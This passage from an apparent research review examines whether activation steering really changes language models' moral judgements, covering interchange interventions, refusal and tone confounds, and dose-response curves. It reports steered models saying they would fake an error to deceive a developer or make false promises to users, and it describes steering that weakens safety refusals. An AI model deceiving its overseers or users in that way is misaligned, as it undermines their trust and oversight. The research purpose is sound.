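The networks give the same verdicts on the four cases and produce the same steering vector. Subtracting the average state with consent from the average state without it gives (0, 1) in A and (0, 0.5) in B, and both become (0, 1) when scaled to length one. Steering with this vector at a dose of 2 makes each network classify all four cases as wrong. An experimenter might reasonably call it a "non-consent vector" in both networks, although no part of B represents consent separately from harm.

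The hypothesis maps Harm to the first number and Consent to the second. The researcher tests it with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one case but replacing part of its hidden state with that part's value from another case. Suppose we run case 1 with the second number from case 4. In the causal model, this combines the harm of the tattoo with the missing consent from the wave, so the verdict should change to "wrong". In network A, the state becomes (1, 1) and the verdict does change. In network B, the second number from case 4 is 0, so the state stays at (1, 0) and the verdict is still "acceptable".

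Geiger and colleagues measure the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Each swap needs a case to run and a case to take the second number from, which makes 16 possible swaps. Network A matches the algorithm in all 16, and network B matches it in 12, or 75%.

Real networks seldom store each variable in its own group of neurons, so researchers usually have to rotate the hidden state to find the variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether the objects match within each pair. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not match these steps to groups of neurons, but they could match them to parts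 of the hidden state after learning a suitable rotation.

### What a swap tests

In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a case that the unsteered model has processed, so the test concerns information that the model computes for itself. The number that is always 0 would fail this test, because swapping one 0 for another changes nothing.

The researcher must also state in advance how the variables combine. Steering towards non-consent might make the verdicts harsher overall. The harm-and-consent algorithm predicts more exactly that removing consent should change the verdict on the tattoo but not the verdict on the wave.

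Steering can come close to this test. A dose of 1 instead of 2 would have distinguished the toy networks, because in case 3 network A would still give "acceptable" and network B would give "wrong". In network A, a dose of 1 happens to equal the natural difference between consent and its absence, so steering case 3 produces exactly the state of case 4. Steering experiments are more informative when the dose matches a naturally occurring difference and researchers look at individual cases as well as the average shift.

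Interchange interventions can also produce unnatural states, even when they swap values between two natural states, as in the disc example. Putting case 2's second number into case 3 gives network B the state (0, 1), which none of its own cases produces. Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by penalising unnatural states while the rotation is being learned. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate.

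Another safeguard is to decide beforehand what counts as an intervention on consent. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a researcher who accepts that a colleague has performed the right intervention only when the results match her own prediction, so no experiment could refute her. Researchers make the same mistake if they conclude, whenever a consent vector fails to change a verdict as expected, that it was never a consent vector.

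Ayonrinde and Jaburi generalise the requirement that an explanation's steps match the model's. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes closely match the model's at each layer, over some range of inputs. The harm-and-consent algorithm is behaviourally faithful to both toy networks, but explanatorily faithful only to A. A steering result by itself doesn't describe any intermediate states that could be compared with the model's.

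This is a high standard, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that different purposes need different levels of precision. A rougher explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model. They also acknowledge that their approach depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics instead. If a model produces its moral verdicts that way, there may be no compact algorithm to find, and the failure to find one would not be a fault of steering in particular.

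### Why almost any algorithm can be made to fit

The stricter standard also has a serious weakness, because whether an explanation meets it depends on how the researcher maps the algorithm to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm with the same outputs, under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden states.

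Network B shows how this can happen. Its states for cases 3 and 4 are identical, but suppose that the missing consent leaves a tiny trace, so that case 4 has the state (0, 0.001) and the verdicts stay the same. The mapping can now be a lookup table that matches each of the four states to a combination of harm and consent. To change Consent, the researcher looks up the desired combination and gives the network the corresponding state. Running case 1 with the consent value from case 4 requires the state for harm without consent. The table lists this as (1, 1), and the verdict becomes "wrong", as the algorithm predicts.

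All 16 swaps now succeed, although the network still doesn't combine harm and consent after this layer. The table combines them instead. No rotation of network B's hidden state could make all 16 succeed.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With non-linear mappings, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, so a perfect score is possible even for a network that can't do the task.

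Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, which they may not always do. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Allowing different mappings could therefore be enough to make two researchers disagree about whether a model uses consent in its moral judgements. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, however, simpler mappings became enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the mapping may reflect something real about what a network has learned.

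### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and being well explained by it. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. That is enough for an interventionist who wants only control and answers to "what if" questions. But they deny that every such claim explains much. We usually want to know how a system will behave in untried cases or after further training, and a good explanation helps us predict this.

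The lookup table fails by this standard. If Ana wants to pierce Ben's ear, the table has no entry for the new state, so we can't use it to predict the verdict. The simple mapping for network A still applies if the network registers consent to piercing in the same place as consent to tattooing. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite evidence that variables located with linear mappings help predict how models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. This is a practical reason to prefer linear mappings where they work, even if networks don't encode everything linearly.

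Their answer also blurs the contrast between control and explanation. If an explanation is good because it predicts new cases, a steering vector can have some explanatory value. Researchers could measure where new, unsteered cases lie along the vector, predict the verdicts from those positions and check how often the predictions are correct. The fairness vector that barely separated posts about fairness from other posts would probably predict verdicts poorly, but other vectors might predict them well. A vector that did would partly explain the verdicts as well as help control them, though we would still not know how the model computes a case's position along it.

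### Following a vector through the network

Researchers can also study how a steering vector produces its effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did this for refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal states on the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change in output.

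About a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. In the two models where the researchers compared vectors built by different methods, the vectors worked through largely the same connections, even though they pointed in rather different directions. Steering depended far more on changing the information that attention carried forward than on changing which earlier tokens the model attended to. When the researchers held the attention scores at their unsteered values, steering became only about 9% less effective on average.

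These results make it much clearer how steering works. The agreement between different vectors suggests that they act through existing mechanisms in the model, which fits the finding that a steered refusal ends up in the same basin as an ordinary one. But Cheng and colleagues traced only the connections from the steered layer onwards, because steering changes nothing before that point. Their account therefore does not explain how the model recognises a request that it should refuse. It also does not establish that an unsteered refusal uses the same connections.

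They also warn that some of the findings may apply only to refusal. Researchers could study a moral verdict in the same way, starting with unsteered runs on pairs of cases that differ only in consent, like the two tattoos. They could trace which connections carry that difference from the words of the story to the verdict, and then check whether a consent vector acts through the same connections.

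## Whether a changed answer is a changed moral judgement

Tracing how a steering vector leads a network to a new moral verdict only makes sense if steering has produced one. The usual evidence is a change in a score, such as the share of answers that forbid an act. But the score can also change because more answers are random, because the model refuses different questions, or because a grader reacts to a change in tone.

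"Judgement" can be defined here without settling whether language models have beliefs. A model judges an act to be wrong if it reliably favours that verdict across repeated questions, different wordings and different answer formats. Steering changes the judgement if the model then reliably favours another verdict. If steering only makes the model less consistent or harder to understand, the judgement may not have changed.

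### Random answers

Suppose a model forbids an act in 90% of its answers. Steering then makes 40% of the answers random between forbidding and permitting, and leaves the other 60% as they were. The share that forbids the act becomes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Suppose a model forbids an act in 90% of its answers, and steering makes 40% of all its answers random, with either verdict equally likely. The share that forbid the act falls to 74%, so the model looks 16 percentage points more permissive, although its moral judgement of the act has not changed. A model that originally forbade the act in 10% of its answers would rise to 26% and look stricter. In general, if the original share is p and a fraction r of the answers becomes random, the share changes by r(0.5 − p). It moves towards 50%, and for a given r it moves furthest in models whose answers were most one-sided.

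Noise will usually look like leniency about rules, because most models start out strict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on its two-option dilemmas. For 19 of them, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 50%, and newer models tended to be stricter than older ones.

Rotating the answer labels doesn't solve the problem. If steering leaves a model able to produce only the letter A, rotation makes A mean "forbid" half the time, so the score still moves to 50%.

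Counting the changes in each direction helps distinguish a real shift from random answers. In the example, 40 of the 100 answers are random, of which 36 originally forbade the act and 4 permitted it. On average half of each group changes, so 18 answers become permissive and 2 become strict. A real shift towards permissiveness would make few answers stricter. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), which studies how far models rely on a text they have been given, counts changes in this way. At one dose, steering helped on 10.2% of the inputs and hurt on none, whereas random answering would have made some correct answers wrong.

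Asking each question many times is even more informative, because an average of 50% can come from a model that is undecided on every dilemma or from one that consistently judges half the acts forbidden and the rest permitted. To separate these cases, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* measures the share of dilemmas on which the model is close to undecided, with a probability between 40% and 60%, and the share on which its preferred action reverses when the story changes. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely undecided about the original stories, yet they often reversed their choice when the story mentioned someone's suffering or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Because the models were so decisive, noise is unlikely to explain these reversals. The reversals came from rewriting the story, but the same two measures would be just as useful in a steering experiment.

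### Refusals and the denominator

A score can also change because the model refuses some questions, even if its other answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas, forbidding the act in 70 and permitting it in 30. Steering then makes it refuse to discuss 30 of those 70, perhaps because they are the most disturbing. That leaves 40 answers that forbid the act and 30 that permit it. If the experimenter excludes refusals, the share of answers that forbid the act falls from 70% to 57% (40/70).

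A safer method is to calculate how much the refusals could change the result. The true rate is 40% if the model would have forbidden the act in none of the 30 missing cases, and 70% if it would have forbidden it in all of them. The unsteered rate of 70% is within this range, so the experiment has not shown a change in judgement.

Giving refusals a neutral score creates a different distortion. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* asks about each dilemma in three formats and averages the results. If a model gives no valid answer at all in one format, that format counts as 0.5. Take a model that breaks the rule with a probability of 0.1 in every format. If steering makes it refuse every time in one of them, the average becomes

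(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.23

That is a rise of 13 percentage points, about as large as the shifts of 5 to 15 points that most models showed when the story changed. The distortion was probably small in the study's main survey, where refusals and invalid answers made up less than 5% of the total for most models. But those models were not steered, and steering can change how often a model refuses.

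The usual quality checks don't necessarily reveal such a change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) mostly studied vectors that they added to a model during fine-tuning and removed before testing. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait, such as making things up, normally teaches the model that trait. Adding the trait's vector during training is supposed to make that learning unnecessary.

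As Tang and colleagues increased the strength of the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. The models still had hallucination scores of 70% or more. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of doses, so checking only coherence and knowledge would have missed the large drop in successful harmful requests.

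Fine-tuning on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened refusals by itself, so the vector probably produced part of this effect by preventing some of that damage. Each result also comes from a single training run. Even so, a moral vector with a similar side effect could change which dilemmas a model answers while its prose and general knowledge look normal.

One refusal test may not be enough either. When Tang and colleagues applied a sycophancy vector to Llama, harmful requests succeeded more often on one test (11.9% instead of 8.2%) and less often on another (about 6.5% instead of 8.5%). In Qwen2.5-14B, there was no overall change on one test and a small improvement on another, but on a third the rate of unsafe answers rose from 42% to 59%. Researchers running moral experiments therefore need to count refusals on their own dilemmas, because a general safety test might not even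 show the right direction of change.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports the share of answers without a clear decision beside every suppression result. This is good practice because it lets readers see how much of an effect might come from a loss of decisiveness. Suppressing the direction the paper studies made such answers more common (41% against 27% in one comparison).

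### Unrelated answers

Some answers are neither refusals nor verdicts. In work on social bias, for example, a model may complete a sentence with a stereotype, a contradiction of the stereotype, or something irrelevant. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models away from stereotypes. In pretrained models, steering suppressed the stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but this difference was not visible in the aggregate scores.

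Suppose, for example, that a model gives 100 answers: 50 stereotyped, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 20 that are irrelevant. If steering turns all 20 irrelevant answers into ones that contradict the stereotype, the stereotyped share of relevant answers falls from 50/80 (62.5%) to 50/100 (50%). The model now looks balanced, but it still gives 50 stereotyped answers.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses a model's hidden states into fewer directions, so that one vector affects more behaviours at once. If they are right, this could be a problem for most moral experiments, because they use instruction-tuned models. A simple remedy is to publish the counts for every kind of answer, including irrelevant ones, rather than only a ratio between two of them.

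### A change of tone

Steering also changes how a model writes. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 11 sets of two-option questions. Several sets concerned moral matters, such as the use of physical force. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on 15 features of its style and argument, including formality, contradiction and depth of reasoning. They tested each feature separately for each model and question set, and 424 of the 495 tests (86%) showed a significant change.

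In one example, the experimenters ask Llama whether it would fake a technical error to avoid telling a developer the truth about an older version of itself. Without steering, the model answers no in formal prose and appeals to honesty. With steering, it jokes that it is perfect, answers yes and calls the trick pragmatic. The experimenters were steering for the new answer, but the casual tone is a side effect. A grader rating the honesty or professionalism of the whole reply could easily respond to both the answer and the tone.

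Two other examples are harder to score. In one, someone offers Qwen money to help with a plan to kick a friend's former boyfriend. Option A agrees to help, and option B refuses because hurting people is wrong. The steered answer gives the letter B, then the words of option A, then a note that the response is "not appropriate or ethical". A program would record a refusal if it read only the letter, but consent if it read the next few words.

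In the other example, the question for Llama is whether it would deceive users with false promises. Option A is yes and option B is no. The steered model writes that it is happy to help, but that it must choose "(B) Yes is not correct". The letter again means no, but the rest of the answer hardly makes sense. Adarsh and colleagues found that ambiguity and contradiction increased significantly in more than 90% of their tests, though both remained fairly rare. In an experiment on moral judgement, answers like these should count as unclear, whatever letter they contain.

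Perplexity, the standard measure of fluency, misses most of this. It is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, and garbled text usually has high perplexity. Its correlation with the 15 features never exceeded 0.38.

Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo the changes in style. They added a second vector for the affected feature, such as formality, while the original steering continued. This restored the feature in about 78% of the cases they selected. When it did, the steered answer stayed the same about 93% of the time, so most of the new answers did not depend on the change in style.

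Formality was an exception in Gemma and Qwen. Among answers that steering had made casual, restoring the formal tone left the preferred option unchanged 96% of the time in Llama, but only 74% in Gemma and 61% in Qwen. One possible reason is that formal replies in the original data often came from a cautious assistant, so the formality vector may also contain some caution. Another is that the casual tone helped to produce the new answers. The experiment can't tell which explanation is right, but it does show that tone and answer are hard to separate in Qwen.

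### Words and choices in economic games

A judge model that rates a trait usually measures how strongly a text expresses it, and a model can sound generous without giving much. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared words with choices by steering Qwen2.5-7B in simple economic games. They built an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, with half the answers written under instructions to be altruistic and half under instructions not to be. A judge model then rated the altruism of each reply in the games, and they recorded what Qwen did with its money.

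In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a dose of 3. If steering had only made the amounts random between $0 and $100, the average could have risen to at most $50. The steered average is only slightly above that, but the model's explanations changed as well. Its use of the word "utility" fell from 0.2 to 0.02 times per reply, while its use of "kind" rose from 0.02 to 1.1. The change in wording is consistent with the change in giving, which is fairly good evidence that steering changed more than the model's manner.

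Steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish down to a dose of −2, but at stronger negative doses its offers rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's hidden states. Another possible explanation is that strong steering damaged the model and made its choices more random, which would also raise a low offer. At extreme doses, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or chose an amount that didn't match its reasoning.

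In the Apology Game, the model has caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. Ratings of altruism tripled between doses of 0 and 5, but the payment rose by only half. Words seem to have changed more than conduct, though the two scales are hard to compare because a payment that starts at $50, for example, can't triple if the maximum is $100.

A vector for forgiveness produced a clearer split between the judge's ratings and the model's choices. As the steering grew stronger, the judge rated the model's replies as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed its trust, the strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing.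 An experimenter who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the vector made the model more forgiving.

The mismatch shows that the rating and the choice measure different things, and both can reflect a moral judgement. Someone who forgives a friend may still lend them less money next time, and the view that forgiveness should restore trust slowly is a recognisable one. A claim about what the model does should be based on the choice.

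Choices are also ambiguous because they depend partly on beliefs about facts. A model might send more money in a game of trust because it cares more about the other player or because it expects to get more back. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others. The expectation vectors had a larger effect on its predictions about other players, so the two are at least partly distinct. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the Dictator Game, where the other player can't give anything back, but it usually does in moral dilemmas. A steered model may approve of a lie because it has become more tolerant of lying or because it now thinks the lie will save someone.

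A high starting score also limits how much steering can raise a trait rating. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* steered two models along 53 traits and had a judge rate each trait from 0 to 100. Both models scored at least 70 for being ethical before steering, and the ethical vector added at most 10 points. Steering had the largest effects on traits that the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration and flattery. A small gain from an ethical vector may therefore reflect only the model's high starting score, while noise or incoherence could still lower that score substantially.

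### Moral scores after steering for something else

Siu and colleagues steered models to refuse less, make fewer things up or show less bias, and then tested behaviours they had not targeted. One test used short scenarios with an agreed moral answer. Steering against refusal often lowered accuracy on this test, by as much as 26%.

The researchers' strongest methods against refusal remove a direction from the hidden states instead of adding a vector, but the problem is the same. They found this direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. If they had started with the moral test, they might have called it a "commonsense morality direction" and could have shown that it reliably affected the score.

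The answers may have changed because the model uses some of the same information to refuse a dangerous request and to condemn a cruel act. That would fit the finding of *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) that different behaviours share parts of a model's hidden states. But the model might also have become more inclined to agree with whatever it read, or less consistent. A model that scored 76% on a two-option test and then started guessing would lose about 26 points too. Siu and colleagues say they describe these effects without claiming to know their mechanism.

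If changing refusals can change moral scores, a vector for care or harm might work partly by making the model more cautious. Experimenters need to measure refusals alongside the moral score to assess this possibility, although a change in refusals would not prove that caution explains the change in the moral score.

Summary measures can make such effects look small. Siu and colleagues combine the unintended changes by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If steering lowers the score on a moral test by 0.26 and leaves nine other tests unchanged, the combined figure is √(0.26² / 10), or about 0.08. Squaring also discards the sign, so a loss of moral accuracy counts the same as a gain. They also publish separate results for each test, which are better suited to questions about moral judgement.

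### Moral preferences across eleven doses

Some steering results are much harder to dismiss as changes of manner. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* steered Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for consequences, emotion and personal relationships. For each vector, the researchers compared a plain dilemma with a version that added a relevant detail, such as a stranger's terrified screams or the victim being a relative. They tested eleven steering strengths, from −5 to +5, on 32 dilemmas not used to build the vectors. After adding the vector, they restored the hidden state to its original length, so steering changed only its direction.

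The probability of choosing the rule-breaking action rose steadily with the dose. The fitted slopes were 0.022 per unit for consequences, 0.026 for emotion and 0.017 for relationships, or about 22, 26 and 17 percentage points over the whole range.

Random answers can't explain shifts of this size. On average, the Llama models in the survey chose the rule-breaking action 46.5% of the time. If the steered model was similar, completely random answers would have changed its rate by only 3.5 points, to 50%. A preference for one letter is also an unlikely explanation, because the experimenters used both orders of the options and one of their question formats requires the model to write out its chosen action.

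Steering also did only modest damage to the model's general performance. Without steering, the model answered 68.8% of the MMLU questions correctly. Doses between −2 and +2 lowered that score by at most one percentage point, and the strongest doses lowered it by about one to three. Steering therefore seems to have changed which action this model prefers.

It is less clear that the vectors changed what their names suggest. A vector for sensitivity to emotion should have little effect on a story with no emotional details, but adding it to the plain dilemmas raised the rule-breaking rate by 0.028 per unit, slightly more than the 0.026 in the emotional versions. The other two vectors showed the same pattern. Removing the model's sensitivity to emotion should only have made its rule-breaking rate in the emotional stories match its unsteered rate in the plain ones, but at the strongest negative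 dose of the emotion vector, the fitted line puts it about 11 points lower.

The researchers describe the effect on plain dilemmas as simulating the missing context. This is reasonable, but a general push towards breaking rules would produce the same results. Their method makes such a push more likely, because it gives the most weight to dilemmas in which the added detail made the model more willing to break the rule, and none to those in which the detail had no effect or the opposite effect. The average may therefore include a direction for permissiveness as well as one for emotion.

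The overall score also understates the loss of accuracy on ETHICS, the benchmark of moral judgement. The table gives the share of correct answers on each of the benchmark's five parts at three doses of the emotion vector.

| Part of ETHICS | Dose −5 | No steering | Dose +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 58.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Utilitarianism | 68.9% | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| Virtue | 86.6% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
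| Deontology | 49.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Justice | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Average | 62.8% | 65.5% | 62.2% |

At a dose of −5, the average falls by 2.7 points, while accuracy on commonsense morality falls by 12.2 points. The scores for deontology and justice are the same at every dose and are about what guessing would produce. The model probably gave nearly the same answer to every question in those two parts, so these scores could hardly have shown any damage, but they make up two-fifths of the average.

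General incoherence doesn't explain the fall in the commonsense morality score, since the scores for utilitarianism and virtue barely changed at the same dose. The vector may have made the model too strict. The model broke fewer rules in the dilemmas at negative doses, and a stricter model might also condemn harmless acts in the benchmark. Separate error rates for harmless and wrongful acts would show whether this happened. If the errors were mostly harmless acts that the model called wrong, the lower score would reflect a change in its moral judgements, even though such a change counts as a loss of ability on the benchmark.

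### Separating judgement from manner

Coherence filters are a sensible first step, because an unreadable answer isn't evidence of a moral view. But dropping such answers, like dropping refusals, changes the denominator. If steering garbles the replies to the most upsetting dilemmas, the remaining set will be milder than the original one. A fair comparison uses steered and unsteered answers to the same remaining dilemmas and reports how many answers were dropped.

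A filter also has to apply at every steering strength. Tang and colleagues briefly tested ordinary steering while the model was running, and subtracting the hallucination vector brought hallucination below 6% in all three models. But in Llama, coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength, so some of the apparent honesty may have come from text too muddled to contain a clear false claim.

Siu and colleagues discard in advance any intervention setting that changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, unintended changes often more than doubled. The filter does not eliminate side effects, because a vector can have little influence on responses to ordinary requests and still affect answers to moral questions.

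Experimenters can only count the side effects they have thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader search that compares free-text replies from the original and altered models to the same prompts, looks for systematic differences and corrects for the number of differences tested. The paper also points out that many tests of a model's character reduce each reply to a single word such as "yes" or "no". Such a test would make the contradictory answer about kicking someone look clear.

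Measuring behaviour means putting the model in a situation where its verdict has a consequence. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) called for tests that resemble the tasks a steered model will perform, and for attention to the probabilities the model gives to different answers as well as to sample texts. For Alex's accidental €30, an experimenter could first ask the steered model what Alex should do, in several formats and with the options in different orders, and then let it act for Alex with control of the bank account. Steering has probably changed the model's judgement if it says that Alex should return everything, gives reasons that support this and transfers the full €30. If it says the same but transfers nothing, steering may only have made it sound honest.

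## What a dose-response curve adds

Experimenters usually repeat a test like the one with Alex's €30 at several doses and plot the results. If the amount returned rises steadily with the dose, the plot looks much more convincing than a single comparison between steered and unsteered answers, though it rules out fewer rival explanations than a similar plot would in medicine, where the method comes from.

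### Why graded effects count as evidence

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, listed nine things to consider before calling a statistical association causal. One was a "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. His example was that deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, which adds a great deal to the fact that smokers die of it more often than non-smokers.

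Nobody had assigned people to smoke, so smokers might have differed from other people in some way that caused the cancer. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes Hill's reply that any such difference would have to be closely linked with smoking and also "with the amount of smoking", so it should be easy to find. Suppose smokers tend to live in polluted cities. That might explain why they get more cancer than non-smokers, but it explains the gradient only if people who smoke 40 cigarettes a day breathe dirtier air than people who smoke 20.

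In a steering experiment, the experimenter sets the dose, so background differences of this kind aren't a concern. But the vector may contain more than the intended concept, and a gradient doesn't help with that. If a care vector also carries some gloom, doubling the dose doubles the gloom too. Similarly, the gradient for cigarettes is good evidence that smoking causes cancer, but it doesn't show which chemical in the smoke is responsible.

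A gradient is worth looking for because it shows that a vector has fine-grained influence in Woodward's sense. But Hill did not mean his list as a set of rules, and *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* criticizes its fame as a checklist. A checklist could easily require every steering curve to be straight, but that requirement would exclude very little.

### Why almost any vector gives a straight line

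Let f(h) be the model's score when its hidden state is h. If f is smooth, meaning that it has no jumps or kinks, then for a small dose α

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α⟨∇f, v⟩

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the score changes with each number in the hidden state. ⟨∇f, v⟩ is the sum of each number in ∇f times the matching number in v. This sum doesn't depend on the dose α, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so for small doses the plot of score against dose is close to a straight line with slope ⟨∇f, v⟩.

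Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and ∇f is (0.3, 0.1). The care vector (0.6, 0.8) has a slope of 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. An arbitrary vector such as (0.8, −0.6) has a slope of 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. Both give straight lines, and only a vector perpendicular to the gradient would have a slope of zero.

In a real model, random vectors have much smaller slopes. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the typical slope of a random vector is about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the steepest possible slope. But a shallow line can be as straight as a steep one. R², the usual measure of straightness, is the share of the variation in the scores that a straight line accounts for. A score calculated from answer probabilities contains almost no random noise, so even a line with a tiny slope can have an R² close to 1.

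The line stays fairly straight at moderate doses too. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) works out the next term in the approximation for a sparse feature whose chance of being active follows an S-shaped curve. The same formula applies to the probability p of choosing an action. If steering shifts the log-odds of the choice by x, then

change in p ≈ p(1 − p)x + ½p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)x²

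The second term bends the line. Suppose an unsteered model breaks a rule with probability 0.1, and the strongest doses shift the log-odds by 0.5 in either direction. The probability then rises by 5.5 percentage points at one end and falls by 3.7 at the other. This bend is noticeable, but a straight line fitted to seven doses, spaced like those of Yu and colleagues, would still have an R² of about 0.98.

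A vector can also produce a straight line because it partly overlaps with another vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested 14 directions, ranging from the difference between two averages to a trained probe. It predicted each direction's effect by assuming that the behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along the difference between the averages. In all six cases, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher, although the predictions were too low in two places. If moral scores behave in the same way, a fairness vector with a cosine of 0.5 to a general approval direction would produce a straight line with half that direction's slope, even if fairness itself had no effect.

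The approximation fails at very large doses. Transformers rescale each hidden state before using it, so once the added vector is much longer than the original state, increasing the dose further changes very little. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the limit that the next-token probabilities approach as the dose grows. The text often becomes unreadable long before the probabilities get close to that limit.

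### What to look for in a curve

The slope of a dose-response line is more informative than how linear it is. The base version of Mistral-7B passed Yu and colleagues' linear-response test for all five foundations, but its reported slope is only 0.13 points per unit of the relative dose ρ. The largest dose, 0.20, therefore changes the score by 0.026 points on a five-point scale. In the instruction-tuned version the slope is 2.62, so the same dose changes the score by about half a point. A random vector of the same length might well match the first slope, but it would be much more surprising if it matched the second.

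Reversing the sign of the dose helps to separate steering from damage. Any effect has a part that changes sign with the dose and a part that both signs have in common:

sign-dependent part = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

common part = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0)

In the base version of Mistral-7B, accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.85 percentage points at a dose of −0.20 and by 2.25 points at +0.20. The part of the change common to both signs is −2.05 points, and the part that depends on the sign is only −0.20 points, as one would expect from general damage. But damage can also be lopsided, as in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy fell by 2.15 points at −0.20 and rose by 0.05 points at +0.20.

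A clean reversal doesn't show that a vector is moral either. According to the approximation, reversing any vector reverses its effect at small doses, so a random vector would also pass this test.

We can check whether a vector mainly affects its target by dividing its slope on the target by its slope on something else. Suppose a care vector raises the care score by 0.20 per unit of dose and the loyalty score by 0.05. The ratio is 4, and it stays at 4 as long as both lines are straight. If it falls towards 1 at higher doses, the vector is probably also causing general damage or some other effect. A stable ratio is evidence of a targeted effect only if it is also large. For the emotion vector in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, the ratio of the slope in emotional stories to the slope in plain ones is only 0.93, so its steady curve is weak evidence of an effect specific to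 emotion.

Slope ratios become misleading when a score approaches the top of its scale. If care starts at 4.5 out of 5, it can rise by only half a point, and the ratio will fall even if the vector is as specific as before. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects slope ratios partly for this reason and partly because its measured responses were not proportional to the dose. It instead compares the doses needed for the same effect. In the care example, we could compare the dose that raises care by 0.2 points with the dose that raises loyalty by 0.2 points.

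The effect should also appear at doses that leave the model's fluency and knowledge intact. Experimenters have to find this range by trial and error. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found that the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples didn't predict how well the vector steered, so experimenters can't use that distance to choose a good dose in advance.

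An average curve can hide cases that move the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun fitted a slope over doses from −1.5 to 1.5 and also recorded how often steering pushed an individual answer the wrong way. Suppose a care vector raises approval by 0.2 per unit in 70 dilemmas and lowers it by 0.1 per unit in 30 others. Average approval rises in a straight line at 0.11 per unit, but anyone using care to explain the model's verdicts still has to explain why approval fell in 30 dilemmas.

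### A specificity gap that grows with the dose

To produce a dose-response curve for specificity, Reblitz-Richardson added each foundation's direction to the hidden states of OLMo-2 7B and measured the effect on continuations about that foundation and about the other five. The specificity gap is the effect on the targeted foundation minus the average effect on the other five, taken over 48 prompts and all six foundations.

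| Dose | Specificity gap | Gap divided by dose |
|---|---|---|
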